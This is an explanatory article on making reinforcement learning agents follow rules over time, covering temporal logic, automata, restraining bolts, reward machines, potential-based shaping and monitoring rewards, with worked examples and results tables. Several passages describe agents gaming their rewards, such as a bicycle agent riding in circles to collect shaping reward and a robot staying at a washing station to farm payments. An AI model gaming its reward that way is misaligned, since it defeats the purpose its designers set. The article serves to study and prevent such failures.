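# Reward shaping, constraints and rule monitors for making reinforcement learning agents follow rules

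## How agents learn from reward, and how rules over time are written

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn numerical rewards. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models. The agent learns only to earn reward, so if the quickest way to do so breaks a rule that the reward doesn't cover, a well-trained agent will break the rule. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler find it "not uncommon" for trained agents to violate human norms. These norms may be ethical (help an injured person), social (keep to the right-hand lane unless passing) or legal (stop at a red light).

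Many rules concern order and timing. For example, a robot might be required to knock before opening a door, or to bring a guest no more than one drink. To make an agent follow such rules, a designer needs an exact language for writing them and a way for them to influence what the agent learns.

### States, actions and return

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next and the reward do not depend on the history before s. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each state. A run that ends, such as one game or one delivery, is called an episode.

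The agent tries to maximise the return, the total reward of a run with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite in endless runs and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that the agent reaches in 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

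Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a corridor of three cells, for example, the agent might get a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, with γ = 0.9. Over several episodes, the estimate for moving forward rises first in the last cell, then in the middle cell, then in the first, and these estimates approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81 respectively.

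Tables become impractical when there are too many states to list. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values from a description or an image of the state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead trains a network to act as the policy, shifting it towards actions that did better than expected and limiting how much each update can change it.

### Why the last state and action are not enough

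*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's state contains its own position and those of the items and people. The rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack.

Suppose the robot stands beside a guest, Ana, with a glass of juice. In one run Ana has had nothing yet, and in another she has just finished a drink, but the robot's state is the same in both. A reward that depends only on the last state and action must then be the same in both runs for handing her the glass. If that reward is positive, the robot can keep collecting it by serving Ana all evening, and if it is zero, the robot has no reason to serve her the first time. The reward therefore has to depend on who has already had what. So does the policy, because a policy that depends only on the current state would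 do the same thing in both runs, even if the rewards took that history into account.

Ordinary requirements raise the same problem. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) give the examples of closing a door whenever the agent has opened it, bringing coffee only after a request, and entering a restricted area only with permission. Rewards for meeting these requirements depend on what happened earlier, and *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that classical learning methods do not apply directly to such rewards.

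The known remedy is to add a record of the past to the state. Once the state includes the fact "someone has asked for coffee", a reward for bringing coffee is Markovian again. The record should be small, since larger state spaces make learning harder. For two guests, the party rule needs four yes-or-no facts (has Ana had a drink, has Ana had a snack, and the same for Ben), which makes 16 combinations, plus one state for when the rule has already been broken. For ten guests, it needs twenty facts, which make over a million combinations.

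Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each kind, they found cases that no Markovian reward captures. One of their examples, with two states and two actions in each, can be restated as an agent that passes two checkpoints and may skip either one, but not both. If the three acceptable policies (skip neither, skip only the first, skip only the second) must all be equally good and optimal, then skipping either checkpoint can't lower the total reward, so skipping both can't lower it either. The result depends on requiring the acceptable policies to be equally good. If they only have to beat the unacceptable one, a small penalty for each skip is enough. Recording earlier skips in the state also solves the problem,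 since the reward can then penalize only the second skip. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for several ways of ranking policies.

### Labels and traces

A rule about guests and drinks may use words that don't appear in the agent's state, which might be a list of coordinates or a screen image. A labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to the set of labels that are true in it. A label is a true-or-false statement, such as "the guest is a minor". *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the labelling function to a set of event detectors. The trace of a run is its sequence of label sets. For example, a robot that waits, knocks, waits and then opens a door produces the trace { }, {knock}, { }, {open}.

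Most research assumes that labels are correct, as Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) point out in *DeepDFA*. Neufeld and colleagues also assume this, but they concede that the assumption is a strong one for many real problems and suggest that something like an object detector could supply the labels. If the detector mistakes a sixteen-year-old for an adult, even a correctly written rule about alcohol will fail.

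Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic to specify the behaviour of concurrent programs, on traces that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for traces that do end, LTLf. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- Next φ (written ○φ): there is a next step, and φ holds there. "At the next step, the robot stands still."
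- Always φ (□φ): φ holds at every step from now to the end. "The robot never enters the bedroom" is □¬bedroom.
- Eventually φ (◇φ): φ holds now or at some later step. "At some point the robot recharges" is ◇recharge.
- φ until ψ (φ U ψ): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. "The robot stays in the kitchen until the host calls" is kitchen U call.

When operators are nested, a formula can mean something different on a finite trace than on an endless one. On an endless trace, □◇closed requires the door to be closed infinitely often, but on a finite trace it requires only that the door be closed at the last step, because no later step could satisfy ◇closed. The conditional form □(request → ◇coffee) keeps its natural meaning, that every request is followed by coffee before the run ends.

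### From a rule to an automaton

Take the rule "do not open the door until you have knocked". The obvious translation is ¬open U knock, and it is slightly wrong. "Until" requires its second part to happen, so a robot that walks past the door without touching it would violate the formula. The rule calls for "weak until", written W, which also accepts runs in which the knock never comes as long as the door stays shut:

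¬open W knock, which is short for (¬open U knock) ∨ □¬open

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state and a set of accepting states, and a fixed transition from each state for each possible set of labels. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state after the last step. Three states are enough for the door rule.

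The automaton starts in *waiting*. If the labels include knock, it moves to *free* and stays there for good. If they include open but not knock, it moves to *broken* and stays there for good. If they include neither, it remains in *waiting*. Both *waiting* and *free* are accepting. (With the ordinary "until", only *free* would be, and that is the whole difference between the two formulas.)

| Step | Compliant run: labels | Automaton | Violating run: labels | Automaton |
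|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | waiting | | waiting |
| 1 | none | waiting | none | waiting |
| 2 | knock | free | open | broken |
| 3 | none | free | knock | broken |
| 4 | open | free | none | broken |

The knock at step 3 of the violating run comes too late to undo the violation. The compliant run ends in *free*, where the robot may keep opening the door without knocking again. A rule that requires a new knock before each opening needs a different automaton, one that returns from *free* to *waiting* whenever the robot opens the door.

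The automaton's state is the kind of record that the party robot lacked, and it holds only what matters about the past for this one rule. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula (2 to the power of an exponential), but Umili and colleagues note that it is often quite small in practice. LTLf cannot express some rules that a finite automaton can check. For example, it cannot require a run to have an even number of steps, which a two-state automaton can check. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, LDLf, that can express everything a finite automaton can check.

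### Three types of rule over time

A safety rule forbids something at every step. An example is "Never serve alcohol to a minor". The agent violates this rule as soon as ◇(alcohol ∧ minor) becomes true, where both labels describe the serving in progress. Neufeld and colleagues use the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's character can eat ghosts. Their simplest norm, "vegan", forbids eating any ghosts.

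An achievement rule requires something to be done before a deadline. For example, once a guest has asked for water, the robot must bring it before the guest leaves. Neufeld and colleagues write the violation of such a rule as ◇(trigger ∧ (¬done U deadline)), meaning that the trigger occurs and the deadline arrives with the task still undone. In their Pac-Man rule "hungry", the character must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. Because the formula uses an ordinary "until", the rule is violated only if the deadline arrives. A game that ends at 60 points with no ghost eaten therefore doesn't violate it, which the designer may not have intended.

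A maintenance rule requires a condition to hold from a trigger until a deadline. For example, a robot must keep a tray level from the moment it picks the tray up until it sets it down. A violation is written ◇(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬condition)), which means the condition fails before the deadline has passed. The door rule is close to this type, with the start of the run as the trigger, the knock as the deadline and a shut door as the condition. The two formulas differ only when the robot knocks and opens the door in the same step, which the weak-until formula allows but the maintenance formula counts as a violation.

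These types differ in when a violation can be detected. A spilled tray or an illegal drink is a violation as soon as it happens, but a robot that has not brought the water breaks its rule only when the guest leaves. Everyday rules often mix these types. For example, "exactly one drink" combines an achievement rule (at least one drink before the party ends) with a safety rule (never a second).

### Where a rule can act on a learner

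A monitor, a component outside the agent, can run the automaton alongside the learner and use the result in three places. The first is the reward. In the door example, the monitor could subtract 10 points whenever the automaton enters *broken*, but an agent with enough to gain behind the door may accept that loss. De Giacomo and colleagues add reward when the agent satisfies a rule, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training.

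A designer can instead change the optimisation problem so that the agent maximises its return subject to a limit, such as an average of at most one unannounced opening per hundred runs. A policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable, however much reward it earns.

The last place is the set of permitted actions. While the automaton is in *waiting*, the monitor removes "open" from this set, then puts it back after the knock.

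## The restraining bolt: paying an agent for following a rule

In the *Star Wars* films, owners attach restraining bolts to their droids to limit what they can do. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a monitor that adds reward when an agent follows a rule. Unlike the device in the films, their bolt doesn't block actions. They designed it for cases where one group builds the agent, another imposes the rule, and the two describe the world in different terms. In the party example, a rule against serving alcohol to minors depends on the guests' ages, which only the bolt can observe.

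Rewards that depend on history predate the restraining bolt. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), attached rewards to formulas about the past and added a record of the past to the state, which they tried to keep small. Brafman and colleagues switched to LTLf and LDLf and used automata to keep the record. They proved that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original, with the same transition probabilities and the same rewards for corresponding runs. Their formulas must refer to facts in the state itself, a requirement that the restraining bolt removes.

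### One step under the bolt

A restraining bolt consists of a set of labels and a list of rules with rewards, (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ). The designer converts each rule φᵢ into an automaton before training starts. Every step then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action from its own state s and the current automaton states q₁, …, qₘ.
2. The world changes. The agent observes its new state s′ and receives its usual task reward, while the bolt observes the new labels ℓ′.
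3. Each automaton reads ℓ′ and moves from qᵢ to qᵢ′.
4. The bolt pays rᵢ for every automaton that is now in an accepting state, and passes the new automaton states to the agent.

The agent doesn't observe the labels or the formulas. It receives the automaton state as an extra input, which a single integer variable can hold, as De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*. The learning algorithm stays the same.

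The bolt gives a reward at every step that ends in an accepting state, so the agent can be rewarded many times for following one rule. Under the rule "At some point the robot recharges", the agent earns the reward from the first recharge until the end of the run. Under "The robot never enters the bedroom", it earns the reward from the first step until it goes in. A designer who wants to give a single reward can add a label, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends, and write the rule so that only a finished run satisfies it. In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues ended the episode as soon as the agent satisfied the rule, which also limits the bolt to one reward.

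### The product construction

The agent now faces a larger decision problem, the product of its original problem and the automata. If the labels ℓ′ follow from the state s′, the product has these parts:

- States: all combinations (q₁, …, qₘ, s).
- Transitions: action a leads from (q₁, …, qₘ, s) to (q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′) with the original probability P(s′ | s, a) if every qᵢ′ is the state that automaton i reaches from qᵢ on reading ℓ′. Otherwise the probability is 0.
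- Rewards: R(s, a, s′) plus the sum of rᵢ over all automata for which qᵢ′ is accepting.

For example, a robot starts in the middle of a row of three cells. The left cell has a washing station. In the right cell the robot delivers a tray, which earns 10 points and ends the run. The rule is ◇wash, and its automaton has two states, *unwashed* and *washed*, of which only *washed* is accepting. The bolt gives a reward of r = 1, and γ = 0.9. The table gives the result of each move and the return if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards.

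| State | Move left | Return | Move right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unwashed, middle | washed, left; reward 1 | 10.81 | unwashed, right; reward 10, run ends | 10 |
| washed, left | stays; reward 1 | 10.81 | washed, middle; reward 1 | 10.9 |
| washed, middle | washed, left; reward 1 | 10.81 | washed, right; reward 10 + 1, run ends | 11 |

In the middle cell, the best action is to go left if the robot is unwashed and right if it has washed. No policy that depends on the cell alone can do this. The robot can reach five of the six combinations in the product, because it can't be in the left cell and still be unwashed.

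The best policy is to wash the tray and then deliver it only if r is between about 0.70 and 1.11. Below that range, the payment doesn't make up for the detour, so the robot does best to deliver the tray unwashed. Above it, the robot does best to stay at the washing station forever and collect the payments. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the bolt needs only the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, though they leave the choice of scale outside their paper. In this example, payments of 0.5, 1 and 2 lead to three different behaviours. A single payment at the end of the run is easier to set, because any amount above about 2.35 makes the robot wash and then deliver.

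### The reduction theorem and its hidden assumption

The main theorem of De Giacomo and colleagues is that learning under a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary learning on the product of the automaton states and the agent's own states. An optimal policy for the product is then also optimal for the original problem, where the agent may use everything it has observed since the start of the run. If so, the agent needs no memory beyond the automaton states and doesn't need to see the labels.

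The proof starts from a larger product with states (q, s, ℓ), which includes the current labels. (Here q stands for all the automaton states together.) The proof then has to show that the value of such a state doesn't depend on ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′, without ℓ, and conclude that

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

The observation is correct for q′, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because s′ and ℓ′ may still depend on ℓ under the paper's own model. De Giacomo and colleagues call that model a loose assumption because one can always add labels until it holds, but the proof then drops whatever information those labels carry. The equation also requires that the next labels and the agent's next state depend on the past only through q, s and the action.

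A simple case violates this condition. Suppose a traffic light is either red or green for a whole run, with equal probability, and the robot can't see it. The rule is never to cross on red, □¬(cross ∧ red), and the rule's automaton is in either *kept* or *broken*. If the robot crosses without a violation, the light must be green, but the automaton stays in *kept*. The value of being at the kerb in *kept* therefore depends on a hidden label, contrary to the proof.

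This alone doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. If the robot's only decision is whether to cross at the same kerb each time, a safe crossing gives it more reason to cross again, and one fixed choice remains optimal. The theorem fails when the robot can reach the same state both with and without knowing the colour of the light.

Suppose half of all runs start at a depot and half start across the road, where the robot's only option is to cross to the depot. At the depot, the robot can end the run or cross the road to make a delivery worth 4 points. The bolt adds 10 points at the end of any run without a violation, and there is no discounting, so ending the run at the depot with no violation is worth 10. If the robot started at the depot, crossing is worth 4 + ½ × 10 = 9 on average, so it should end the run. If it has already crossed safely, crossing again is worth 4 + 10 = 14, so it should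 cross. In both cases, the automaton is in *kept* and the robot is at the depot.

| Policy at the depot while the rule is unbroken | Average total per run |
|---|---|
| Cross only after an earlier safe crossing | 9.5 |
| Always cross | 9 |
| Always stay | 8.5 |

All three policies cross after a violation, since the robot then has nothing to lose. Only the first policy is optimal, and it needs memory that the bolt doesn't supply. Choosing at random between crossing and staying can't beat 9 either. A third automaton state, "has crossed safely", would solve the problem. But De Giacomo and colleagues prescribe the minimal automaton, which merges that state with *kept* because the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

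The same proof step appears in the 2018 preprint and the version published in 2019, and the 2020 summary refers back to it. The gap doesn't matter when the labels are determined by what the agent sees, as in the washing example. But it affects one of the paper's tests, the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent sees the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, and the ball's path depends on which bricks are left. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the agents learned the rule anyway. Their policies may have been good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy for the product would be optimal for the game.

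### Reward machines

The restraining bolt is closely related to the reward machine, an automaton that outputs a reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine consists of a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a function δᵤ that gives the next state for each state and set of labels, and a function δᵣ that gives the reward for the same pair. It can describe an agent's entire reward, including its task, and can express loops, sequences and conditions (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020, *Reward Machines*). A rule with a reward r becomes a reward machine if its automaton outputs r on every transition into an accepting state.

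Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, lets the learner use the machine's structure. It keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. After every step, it works out what the reward and next state would have been from each machine state, and updates all the tables. In the washing example, the learner would need only one move from the middle cell to the right cell to learn that the move earns 10 points when unwashed and 11 when washed. An agent under a restraining bolt has to try the move both unwashed and washed, because it sees only the current automaton state. But a designer can attach the same bolt to different agents, or different bolts to the same agent.

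With a table for each machine state, this algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this for labels that are a function of the state the learner sees, so the product is an MDP and the problem with the traffic light can't arise.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, later studied agents that see only part of the world. One of their examples has three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and the agent, which sees only the room it is in, earns 1 point for eating it. A machine that simply pays 1 point per cookie gives the right rewards but doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie might be. A machine with four states (no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, a cookie in the blue room) does. They call a machine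 "perfect" if

P(o′, r | entire history) = P(o′, r | o, u, a),

where o is what the agent currently observes, u is the machine state, and o′ and r are the next observation and the reward. If a machine is perfect, any policy that is optimal among those based on o and u is optimal overall. The restraining bolt's theorem needs a condition of this kind. The two-state automaton for the traffic light fails it, and the version with the extra state "has crossed safely" meets it.

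Another follow-up, *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021), deals with errors in the bolt's own perception. It uses image classifiers to estimate the probability of each label. The bolt treats a label as true if its probability is at least 0.5, but subtracts some reward if the probability is 0.9 or lower. In one test on a small grid, an agent could satisfy a rule by visiting either of two corners. It chose the corner that the classifier recognised reliably over the one that never scored above 0.87. Verma and colleagues restate the reduction theorem without the missing condition, so they don't close the gap.

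### The cost in extra states

Each rule multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) defines the state overhead as the number of states in the product minus the number in the original problem. The washing rule turned three states into six, so its overhead is three.

The overhead can be far larger. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent performs sequences of actions, receives a command, and earns a reward if it next repeats any sequence of n actions that it performed before the command. The formula for this task is only about n² long. With two actions there are 2ⁿ possible sequences, and the automaton has to record which of them the agent has performed, so it needs at least on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 3 there are 256 possible sets of sequences to tell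 apart, and for n = 5 there are more than four billion. No method can produce a reward machine for this task that avoids this growth. Most automata are far smaller, and a designer can check the size of a particular one before training.

When there are several rules, a designer can sometimes save states by merging their automata into one reward machine. Brafman and colleagues had shown that the product of minimal automata is also minimal if it must record which rules the agent has satisfied. But the agent's return depends only on the total reward, so the 2020 method adds up the rewards of all the automata and merges any combinations of states that would yield the same total rewards whatever happens next.

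The paper's largest reduction in states comes from n rules about a row of n switches. Rule i gives 1 point if, at step i, switch i is on and all the others are off. The automaton for rule i has to count to i, so the product of all n automata has about 1 × 2 × … × n = n! combinations of states. The merged machine needs only one counter, with about n states, because it can check the relevant switch at each step. For ten rules, this is about ten states instead of more than 3.6 million. The factorial overstates the practical gain because all the automata count the same steps, so no run can reach some of these combinations. A learner that stores only the states it meets would save less.

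Merging can leave the product the same size but never makes it larger. If "eventually a" is worth 1 point and "always b" is worth 2, the four combinations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, so none can be merged. Merging also discards more information about the past, which could matter to an agent that can't see the labels.

### No guarantee of compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues write at one point that, with enough training, the learned policy will in general satisfy the rule. The washing example shows why this claim is too strong. If the bolt gives a reward of 0.5, the optimal policy is to skip the wash, and more training only brings the robot closer to that policy. In their conclusions, they are more careful and do not promise compliance during or after training.

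During training, the agent learns by trial and error what the bolt rewards, and may break the rule in the process. In the experiments, the agents took a random action about a fifth of the time (an exploration rate of 0.2). De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that training takes place in a simulator.

Even after training, the agent may be unable to comply, because a bolt can contain any formula about any labels, including one that no policy could satisfy. To prove that a trained policy follows the rule, a designer needs a model of how the agent's actions affect the labels, and can then use model checking, which examines every possible run of the model. Training with a restraining bolt does not require such a model, so the designer would have to build one.

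## Added rewards that guide learning and added rewards that change the goal

A restraining bolt adds reward to make an agent do something that its own task doesn't reward. Designers also add reward to help an agent discover sooner what its task already rewards. Both practices are called reward shaping, but reward added to help learning should leave the best policy unchanged, while reward added to enforce a rule that conflicts with the task's reward has to change it.

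*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes shaping as training an agent on R + F, the task reward plus an added term, while still judging it by R alone. The agent may pursue F at the expense of R. In a well-known 1998 case, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the added reward without reaching the goal.

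### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then adds the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

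(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless run, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer can make this term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. Either way, the new return is

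G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Every run from s₀ loses Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so every policy's average return falls by that amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument applies from any state s. The best achievable return after each action falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

For the bicycle, the potential could increase as the agent gets closer to the goal. The agent would then gain reward by riding towards the goal and lose it by riding away. A full circle would start and end at the same potential, so the agent couldn't gain from it.

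A good potential can speed up learning even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora explained why in 2003 for Q-learning with a table. A learner that receives the added term and starts with all its Q-values at zero makes the same updates as a learner without the added term that starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). The potential thus acts as an initial guess that experience later corrects, and a bad guess can slow learning. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

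### A forbidden short cut

Suppose a robot at a junction has to deliver a tray. The shortcut through a bedroom returns 10 points, and the route through the corridor returns 8. A rule forbids entering the bedroom, but without discounting, the robot prefers the bedroom route by 2 points.

A designer might try to make the corridor more attractive by assigning potentials of 1 to the junction, 5 to the corridor, and 0 to both the bedroom and the end of the run.

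| Route | Added on entering | Added on finishing | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Corridor | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 8 | 7 |

The robot earns 4 points for entering the corridor but loses 5 on leaving it, and the gap between the two totals is still 2. Other potentials would not change this gap, because the totals are always 10 − Φ(junction) and 8 − Φ(junction).

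A penalty of 3 for entering the bedroom makes the lawful route the better choice, since it is worth 8 and the short cut is then worth 7. A penalty of exactly 2 produces a tie, and a smaller one leaves the short cut ahead. Finding a sufficient penalty is harder when several rules conflict. The designer can't get the same effect by giving the bedroom a potential of −3, because the robot would lose 3 points on entering and get them back on leaving.

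Enforcing a rule against the agent's interest therefore requires an added reward that isn't potential-based. But not every such reward changes the agent's choice. A penalty of 1 isn't potential-based and leaves the robot's choice unchanged, though it would reverse the choice if the short cut were worth 8.5. Ng, Harada and Russell proved only that any form of added reward that isn't potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environment.

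### Potentials at the end of a run

The guarantee depends on the potential's value when the run ends. Suppose the designer gives the states of the rule's automaton potentials of 3 for *kept* and 0 for *broken*, and forgets to set them to zero at the end. The run starts in *kept*. If the robot enters the bedroom, it loses 3 points and finishes with 10 − 3 = 7. If it takes the corridor, the automaton stays in *kept*, nothing is added, and the robot finishes with 8. The potential has reversed which route scores higher. If the potential is set to zero at the end, the corridor run also loses 3 points when it finishes. The totals are then 7 and 5, which restores the original 2-point gap.

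This mistake happens to enforce the rule, but in general it can push an agent towards any final state with a high potential. Giving all final states the same non-zero potential isn't safe either, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the length of the run. If γ = 0.9 and every final state has a potential of 10, the agent keeps 5.9 points when it finishes after 5 steps and 3.5 when it finishes after 10. It may then prefer a poor ending it can reach quickly to a better one that takes longer. According to Bahrpeyma, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and the usual way to ensure this is to give final states a potential of zero.

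### Potentials from an automaton

Potentials can't make an agent follow a rule that reduces its reward, but they can help once compliance is rewarded. If the agent earns this reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, it may never find the sequence by chance. The rule's automaton tracks the agent's progress, so a designer can compute potentials from that progress.

Camacho, Chen and colleagues first presented this method in 2017 and developed it in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2018). In their example, a robot earns 100 points for making sure a patient takes medicine after eating lunch. The automaton's states have potentials of 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medicine. At the end of the run, the robot loses points equal to the potential of the automaton's current state.

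Without discounting, and with the rule's reward given only once, a successful robot gets 50 shaping points after lunch. After the medicine it gets another 50 plus the reward of 100, and at the end it loses the 100 shaping points. Its total is 100, the same as without shaping. A robot that stops after lunch gets 50 points and loses them at the end. Without the final deduction, it would keep 50 points for a rule it hadn't satisfied.

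The potentials in this example rise as the automaton gets closer to an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues also suggest giving a potential of zero to states from which the rule can no longer be satisfied, and the same positive potential to all others. To encourage early success, they suggest multiplying all potentials by (T − k)/T, where k is the current step and T the length of the run. The potentials then change over time. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each step subtracts the old state's potential at departure and adds the new state's discounted potential at arrival. If a program stores past steps and reuses them for training, the terms no longer cancel when it updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step.

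Camacho and colleagues tested their potentials on planners, programs that search for good actions by simulating a known model. In one problem, a student had to pass every course and take each one only after its prerequisites. With four years of four courses each, four versions of the planner PROST never succeeded in 30 attempts without shaping, and always succeeded with it. In another problem, the planner fought a fire on a grid of nine cells and earned 100 points for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. PROST ran out of memory without shaping and averaged between 617 and 637 points with it, compared with 263 for doing nothing. These are large gains, but a planner can look ahead in its model and a learning agent can't. The tests therefore don't measure how much training the potentials would save a learner. (The designers of the restraining bolt also used some shaping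 in their own tests, without documenting it.)

### Four-valued monitoring rewards

An ordinary restraining bolt checks only whether the trace so far satisfies the rule. In their 2020 paper on merging automata, De Giacomo and colleagues also check whether later steps could change that. The designer specifies a rule and four rewards, one for each possible status, and the monitor gives the matching reward at every step.

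They apply this to cliff walking, a standard exercise in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff. The rule is ¬cliff U goal, and a fall ends the run.

| Status of the rule | Meaning | In the cliff example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporarily true | satisfied, but the agent can still break it | never occurs | 0 |
| Temporarily false | not satisfied, but the agent can still satisfy it | on the way | −1 |
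| Permanently true | satisfied, whatever happens next | at the goal | +1 |
| Permanently false | broken, whatever happens next | over the cliff | −100 |

If the agent reaches the goal in 13 moves, it gets −1 twelve times and then +1, for a total of −11 without discounting. A safer path of 17 moves gives −15. An agent that falls on its third move gets −2 − 100 = −102. These values make the agent hurry and keep it away from the cliff, as long as it can find the goal. But an agent that wanders for 150 steps without finding the goal gets −150, which is worse than the −100 for jumping off on the first move. A designer who allows long runs needs a larger penalty for falling or a smaller penalty per step.

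The total reward also depends on when the run ends. If the run continued after the status became permanent, the monitor would give +1 or −100 again at every later step. An agent that fell with ten steps to go would lose another 1,000 points.

The automaton for the rule can distinguish the four values without extra states. A non-accepting state is temporarily false if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and permanently false otherwise. Similarly, an accepting state is temporarily true if some path leads from it to a non-accepting state, and permanently true otherwise.

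Unlike a potential, a monitoring reward can change the best policy, because it rewards or penalizes the status itself at every step and later steps don't cancel this out. Suppose a robot must bring a guest coffee at some point before the end of the party. If the monitor subtracts 1 point for every step on which the rule is temporarily false, the robot has a reason to drop its other work and bring the coffee immediately, although the rule allows it to wait. Setting the penalty to zero would remove this incentive. A designer who only wants to guide the robot could instead use the four statuses to set potentials. De Giacomo and colleagues describe how their method would apply to several standard exercises, but they don't report training an agent with it.

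### Monitors that measure degrees of satisfaction

Even with four values, the signal stays the same until the status changes, so an agent on its way to the goal gets −1 whether it is one step away or fifty. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a quantitative version of LTLf in which every label has a value between 0 and 1. "Not φ" has the value 1 − φ, and "φ and ψ" has the lower of the two values. "Always φ" has the lowest value φ has reached so far, and "eventually φ" has the highest. At every step, the monitor gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight chosen by the designer.

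One of the tests is Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. The rule "always balanced" has a weight of 4. Once the pole has tilted by 6 degrees, the rule's value stays at 0.5 or lower for the rest of the run, so the agent gets at most 2 points per step from it. A Boolean monitor, which treats labels as either true or false, would still give the agent 4.

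For rules that only forbid something, Adalat and Belardinelli add a veto. After a violation, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run, and the agent gets nothing from the other monitors. If the fixed reward is zero, the agent loses whatever reward it would still have received. This deters violations early in a run but is a weak deterrent near the end, when little reward remains.

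Agents were trained in 12 environments with three sources of reward: the environment's own reward function, a Boolean monitor and a quantitative monitor. They used tabular Q-learning in the grid worlds and PPO elsewhere. The results below are the percentage of the task completed by the end of an episode, averaged over training.

| Environment | Own reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
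|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
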